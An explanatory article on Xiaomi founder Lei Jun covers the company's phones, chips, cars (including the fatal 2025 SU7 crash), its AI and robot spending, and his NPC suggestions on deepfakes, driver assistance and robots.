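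The average Xiaomi phone sold for a record 1,486 yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 40% more than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that Lei was right, because much more expensive memory chips had pushed up prices, and the record is still well below the price of the first Xiaomi phone. Xiaomi's share of Chinese sales of phones priced at 6,000 yuan and above rose by 1.2 percentage points, which is stronger evidence.

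Lei's attempts to design processors also depend on expensive phones. Xiaomi launched its first processor, the Surge S1, in 2017, but stopped designing main processors in 2018. It kept making simpler chips, for tasks such as charging, and resumed work on a main processor in 2021. Lei said the project had cost 13.5 billion yuan by the time the new processor, the XRING O1, launched in May 2025. If Xiaomi spread that over 10 million phones, it would come to 1,350 yuan each, more than many Xiaomi phones cost. Xiaomi can recover the money only with expensive models or over many years, and it still buys most of its processors from other companies.

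### Cars

Lei announced on 30 March 2021 that Xiaomi would invest US$10 billion in electric cars over ten years and that he would lead the business himself. He called it the last big venture of his career. The first car, the SU7 saloon, went on sale in March 2024 from 215,900 yuan, and the YU7 SUV followed in June 2025. In September 2026 Xiaomi added larger models with a petrol engine that recharges the battery.

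The cars only partly follow the model Lei used for phones. Xiaomi sells them directly and uses the same brand and software as its phones, so it can reach phone owners cheaply. But it builds the cars in its own factory, and a fault in one can kill people.

On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to data from the car that Xiaomi published three days later, the driver-assistance system was steering at 116 kilometres an hour when the car approached roadworks that closed its lane. The system detected an obstacle, sounded a warning and began to slow the car down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 kilometres an hour, between two and four seconds after the warning. It then caught fire.

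At 116 kilometres an hour a car covers 32 metres a second, so the warning came no more than about 130 metres before the barrier. An attentive driver who brakes hard needs around 100 metres to stop from that speed. Someone who had stopped watching the road would have had very little chance of stopping in time. The system was Level 2, so the driver had to watch the road at all times, and according to Xiaomi's data it had earlier warned the driver to keep both hands on the wheel.

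Relatives said the doors would not open after the crash. Xiaomi replied that it could not yet examine the car. It said the fire had not started by itself and probably resulted from the impact. It also said the emergency braking on this version did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

Critics objected to the way Xiaomi and its competitors advertised these systems as "intelligent driving", which encouraged buyers to trust them more than a Level 2 system deserves. In April 2025 the Chinese government told carmakers to stop exaggerating, and Xiaomi changed the name to "assisted driving". That September it recalled almost 117,000 SU7s for a software update, because the motorway system might fail to recognise or handle unusual situations. The recall makes it hard to put all the blame for the Anhui crash on the driver, although it does not prove that this fault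 caused the crash.

On 1 April 2025, Lei wrote that Xiaomi would not evade its responsibility after the crash, and he offered condolences to the families. Many people thought he had taken too long to respond. In May he called the weeks since the crash the hardest time since he founded the company. He has also made proposals on driving rules as a deputy to the National People's Congress.

### AI, robots and the results for 2026

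Xiaomi introduced its own AI language models, MiMo, in April 2025. A year later Lei announced that the company would invest at least US$8.7 billion in AI over three years. Xiaomi is also developing robots, which have worked eight-hour shifts delivering materials to the production line in tests at its car factory, according to the Chinese news report *小米三季度营收1072亿元，汽车业务收入超239亿元、交付超10万辆* (凤凰网, 2026).

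As of September 2026, Xiaomi planned to spend 200 billion yuan on research over five years, an average of 40 billion a year. That is slightly more than its current rate of about 37 billion a year, based on the 9.2 billion it spent in the third quarter. The bigger change is in AI's share of research spending, which was a little over 30% in the first nine months of 2026. Lei's promised AI spending amounts to about 19 billion yuan a year, almost half of the planned total, although some of it may go on equipment that does not count as research.

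Xiaomi has to pay for all this in a bad year. Its third-quarter profit fell 68% to 3.9 billion yuan, mainly because memory chips cost more and competition grew, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi's Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). Revenue fell 5% to 107.2 billion yuan. Xiaomi shipped 29% fewer phones, but higher prices kept phone revenue almost level at 45.6 billion yuan.

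Phones now bring in 43% of Xiaomi's revenue, down from 70% in 2017, and the division that includes cars and AI brings in 22%. Internet services bring in 9%, the same as in 2017, so the company Lei presented to investors as an internet business has since grown mostly by selling more kinds of hardware.

The car and AI division lost 3.4 billion yuan in the quarter. Its gross margin was 19.2%, which was not enough to cover research, shops and other expenses. Xiaomi delivered 100,975 cars, 7% fewer than a year earlier.

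Sales have improved since the new models arrived. According to 凤凰网's *小米汽车11月交付量超过5万台，连续两个月单月交付突破5万辆* (2026), Xiaomi delivered more than 50,000 cars in each of October and November, bringing its total for the first eleven months of 2026 to more than 386,000. Each of its four models sold more than 10,000 units in October. Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, expects memory prices to stay high until at least mid-2027 and plans to start selling the cars in Germany in the second half of that year.

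## What has he proposed as a deputy to the National People's Congress?

Lei usually publishes a few policy suggestions around the annual meeting of the National People's Congress in March, and most of them concern industries Xiaomi works in. One of his suggestions in 2025 was a law against the misuse of AI to imitate people's faces and voices.

### The office and its powers

NPC deputies are elected indirectly, most of them by provincial congresses, for five-year terms. According to Wikipedia, Lei joined Beijing's city congress in 2012 and entered the NPC in 2013 as a deputy for Guangdong province. He has represented Beijing since 2018, and his third term runs from 2023 to March 2028.

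Deputies serve part-time and keep their own jobs. The full congress of almost 3,000 people meets for only about ten days a year. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, an independent guide to the legislature, it is fair to call the congress a rubber stamp because it has never voted down anything on its agenda. The Standing Committee, which has about 170 members and meets about every two months, passes most of China's laws.

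A single deputy can submit a suggestion (jianyi), usually to a government agency. A motion (yi'an) asks the legislature to act and needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies. Some English reports confuse the two. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) calls Lei's face-swapping proposal a motion, but the Chinese text, which the technology news site Laoyaoba (2025) reproduces, calls it a jianyi. A motion would not necessarily have achieved more, because the NPC, according to NPC Observer's *January 2024* (2024), has not acted directly on one from its deputies in decades.

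Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025), the state bodies responsible for a suggestion must consult the deputy who made it and reply within three months, or six if the matter is complicated. They do not have to do what the deputy asks. Kong writes in *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* (2026) that deputies made 9,160 suggestions at the March 2025 session, about three each, and that officials divided them among 211 bodies on 26 March. By November every deputy had received a reply, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025).

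Officials also influence suggestions before deputies submit them. *May 2025*, an issue of a newsletter about the NPC, explains that since 2020 the Standing Committee has arranged for agencies to brief deputies on their priorities and recommend topics (Changhao, 2025). Provincial delegations also screen drafts, although Changhao thinks this affects motions more than suggestions. So when the government does something Lei has asked for, it may have been planning to do it anyway.

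### From the internet to AI lessons, 2013 to 2024

In 2015, Lei asked the government to make the internet industry part of its national strategy, according to China Daily's *Proposals from business tycoons* (2015). *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (Zhang, 2019) lists three of his suggestions for that year: developing the Internet of Things (everyday devices that connect to the internet), speeding up a law on commercial space flight, and making information technology accessible to everyone. After the 2020 Covid-19 outbreak, Lei proposed helping older people use digital services and improving health data systems in rural counties, Finet reports.

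Lei regularly made proposals about cars after Xiaomi decided to make them. In March 2022, a year after announcing the car business, he asked for more support for fast chargers and for a standard way to measure the industry's carbon emissions, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2022). In 2023 he proposed that carmakers share data and that the government relax its limits on modifying cars. Yang (2023) reported in the *China Securities Journal* that he also called for a national plan for humanoid robots.

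In 2024 he turned to AI education. Ma (2024) reported in the Chinese edition of *Global Times* that Lei argued China had too few leading AI specialists and even fewer people who could combine AI with another field. Lei proposed teaching all children the basics of AI during China's nine years of compulsory schooling. Under his proposals, universities would spend more on AI, hire teachers from abroad and from companies, and offer introductory AI courses to students of other subjects. Large technology companies would take on student interns and work with commercial training providers to train workers.

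A child who started school that autumn would not finish compulsory education until 2033, so only the university and company measures could ease the shortage soon. Those measures would also give companies like Xiaomi more people to hire.

### Face-swapping and voice imitation

Lei had been a target of AI fakes himself before he raised the problem in 2025. During the national holiday in October 2024, people used AI to imitate his voice in short videos in which he seemed to swear about traffic jams, holiday arrangements and video games. The clips spread so widely that Xiaomi's legal department noticed them. On 4 March 2025 Lei called himself "one of the primary victims" of such fakes, according to TMTPOST's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025).

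Many of these clips were jokes, but other fakes did more serious harm. Swindlers had posed as the actor Jin Dong to take people's money, and Jin called for rules on face-swapping the same week Lei did, according to press coverage listed in the OECD's *Lei Jun Urges Strict Regulations on AI Face-Swapping and Voice Synthesis* (2025).

In his suggestion, Lei acknowledged that the technology is useful in films, advertising and social media. He said misuse is hard to stop because anyone can easily find pictures and recordings of other people, the tools require little skill, and the culprits are good at hiding.

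Lei criticized China's existing rules on AI-generated content for ranking too low in the legal system, for being scattered and mostly stating general principles, and for leaving several agencies with overlapping or unclear duties. Victims therefore have to rely on separate provisions about privacy, reputation and the use of a person's likeness. The low rank matters because government agencies wrote these rules, and in China only a law from the NPC or its Standing Committee can create a crime.

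The existing law is stronger than Lei's account suggests. China's Civil Code already forbids violating someone's rights by faking their likeness, and it gives voices similar protection. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in favour of a voice actor after companies had used her voice in an AI product without her consent. She knew whom to sue, but the victim of an anonymous clip usually doesn't, and a new law would not by itself solve that problem.

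Lei's main remedy was a law on a specific AI problem, such as face-swapping, rather than on AI as a whole. It would limit how the technology can be used, improve the rules on evidence and increase the penalties for crimes committed with AI. Lei did not say what the limits should be, which is the hardest part to decide. A ban on every imitation made without consent would also stop satire, while a ban on fraud alone would leave many of the clips of Lei legal.

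He also wanted online platforms to develop tools to recognise AI-generated content and to improve how they check posts, handle complaints and respond to emergencies. Software companies, banks and telecoms operators would share the responsibility. These measures could help victims sooner than heavier penalties would, because a platform can remove a clip without knowing who made it.

However, detection tools make mistakes. If a platform receives 10 million genuine videos a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them as fake will flag 100,000 a day. Platforms would need a quick way to correct such errors, which Lei's text does not cover.

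His third remedy was public education. People would learn how to report fakes, protect recordings of their faces and voices, and look for flaws in suspicious videos. He was most concerned about the young, who are curious about new technology, and the old, who often know less about it. Schools would add ethics to their AI textbooks, and older people would get their own information sessions. Looking for flaws will become less useful as fakes improve. It is safer to teach people to call back on a known number when a relative seems to be asking for money, because that works however good the imitation is.

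Other deputies made similar proposals. Li Dongsheng, founder of the electronics company TCL, also asked for a law and wanted platforms to label all AI-generated content, Global Times reports.

### The rules that followed

The government published its final rules on labelling AI-generated content on 14 March 2025, ten days after Lei released his suggestion. The rules took effect on 1 September. Companies that provide AI tools must add a hidden label to the file's data and, where content could mislead the public, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check for hidden labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

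Lei can't take credit for the labelling rules. He notes in his text that the public consultation on the draft had already ended, and officials did not send the year's suggestions to the agencies until twelve days after the final version came out. The rules also fall short of his main request, because they come from government agencies and create no new crimes.

At the end of April 2025 the internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including face-swapping and voice imitation. In October the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article covers research, ethics and risk monitoring in general terms and sets no specific limits on face-swapping.

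Deputies have also repeatedly submitted motions for a general AI law. The NPC's committees reported no meaningful progress on such a law in their reviews of the 2025 motions, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

### Cars, devices and number plates in 2025

Lei's other four suggestions in 2025 all concerned products that Xiaomi makes. He wanted the provinces to recognise each other's tests of self-driving cars by the end of that year. He hoped mass-produced cars would be able to drive themselves on motorways and in cities in 2026, with special insurance and a clear legal right to use the roads. China approved Level 3 cars for trials at the end of 2025, but they were not yet widely on sale in March 2026, according to the car news service Internet Info Agency (2026).

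In the same suggestion, Lei asked for strict control over terms such as "intelligent driving" and an end to exaggerated advertising. Xiaomi was using that term for its own Level 2 system at the time and changed the name only after the fatal SU7 crash at the end of the month.

He proposed that AI devices, including phones, cars and robots, have a first set of common standards by 2027 and two or three leading operating systems by 2030. He also wanted public money for research, including work on powerful chips, and subsidies for buyers of the devices. In another proposal, he asked carmakers and charging companies to share data so that drivers could find available chargers in one place, and called for common connections for in-car accessories.

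Lei's most modest suggestion was about the green number plates on China's electric cars, which he said clash with many body colours. He asked the authorities to reconsider the design and add a QR code and a built-in chip, starting with trials in a few cities.

### Robots and driving tests in 2026

Lei made five suggestions in 2026, covering humanoid robots, driving safety, engineering education, the use of technology for charity, and factory tourism. He compared today's humanoid robots to apprentices because they are expensive, unreliable and able to do only a few factory jobs. He proposed that by 2027 robots in certain industrial jobs should average more than 10,000 hours between failures and complete over 99% of their tasks.

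At 20 hours a day, 10,000 hours is about 500 days, and the trade publication Gasgoo's *2026 Two Sessions* (2026) describes this as 500 days without a failure. But the target is an average, so a factory with 100 such robots would still have a failure about every five days.

The target of completing 99% of tasks is also demanding. Xiaomi's robots succeeded in 90.2% of installation attempts during trials at its car factory, according to Internet Info Agency. To reach the target, they would have to cut their failures from 98 in every 1,000 attempts to 10. Lei asked for subsidies for the industry and wanted factories to give robots more work, including assembly, welding and painting, according to SMM's *Lei Jun's 2026 Two Sessions Proposals Address Electric Vehicles, Humanoid Robots* (2026).

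His proposals on driving were stricter than those of the year before. More than 60% of new Chinese passenger cars had Level 2 driver assistance in the first three quarters of 2025, and many drivers wrongly believed it let them stop watching the road. Lei proposed making it a traffic offence to use a Level 2 system with hands off the wheel and eyes off the road. He also wanted carmakers to have clearer duties to advertise their systems accurately and teach customers how to use them.

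He also proposed adding questions about these systems to the driving test and gradually giving them more weight, Internet Info Agency reports. This would not reach the many people who already have a licence, so the training from carmakers matters more at first.

In his suggestion on education, Lei said there was a shortage of one million people who understand both cars and software. He asked the education ministry to make intelligent electric vehicles a separate major and to support more teaching by engineers from industry.

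### Xiaomi's interest in the proposals

Critics can reasonably object that Lei uses his seat to ask for rules and subsidies that help Xiaomi. Most of his recent suggestions could benefit the company, though some would also burden it.

| Proposal | Possible gain for Xiaomi | Possible cost to Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for AI devices (2025) | Higher sales and cheaper research | None obvious |
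| Legal status for self-driving cars (2025) | New features to sell | More liability when the car is driving |
| Face-swapping law (2025) | Protection for Lei's image and the brand | Stricter rules for its own AI products |
| Support for factory robots (2026) | Help for its robot business and factory | None obvious |
| Penalties for misusing Level 2 (2026) | More of the blame for crashes falls on drivers | Tighter limits on its advertising |

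The usual reply to concerns about conflicts of interest is that deputies are supposed to bring knowledge of their trade. The law on deputies supports this, since deputies are expected to keep their jobs and base their suggestions on real conditions. It forbids them to interfere in bidding or do disguised business for personal gain, but does not require them to declare an interest when they make a suggestion. Lei can therefore ask for a subsidy that would go partly to Xiaomi, as long as he does not use his position to win it for the company.

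This reply is more convincing for standards and safety rules than for subsidies. A carmaker is well placed to notice that chargers don't work together or that drivers misunderstand Level 2. But anyone can see that a subsidy would help their own industry, and Lei has an obvious reason to overestimate its benefits to everyone else. The agencies that receive his suggestions should give his requests for money less weight than his technical advice.

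The objection is weakest for the face-swapping proposal. Xiaomi would gain little from it beyond protection for Lei, its best-known representative, and video platforms would bear much of the cost. Lei's own venture firm, Shunwei, has backed ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own two of the largest platforms.
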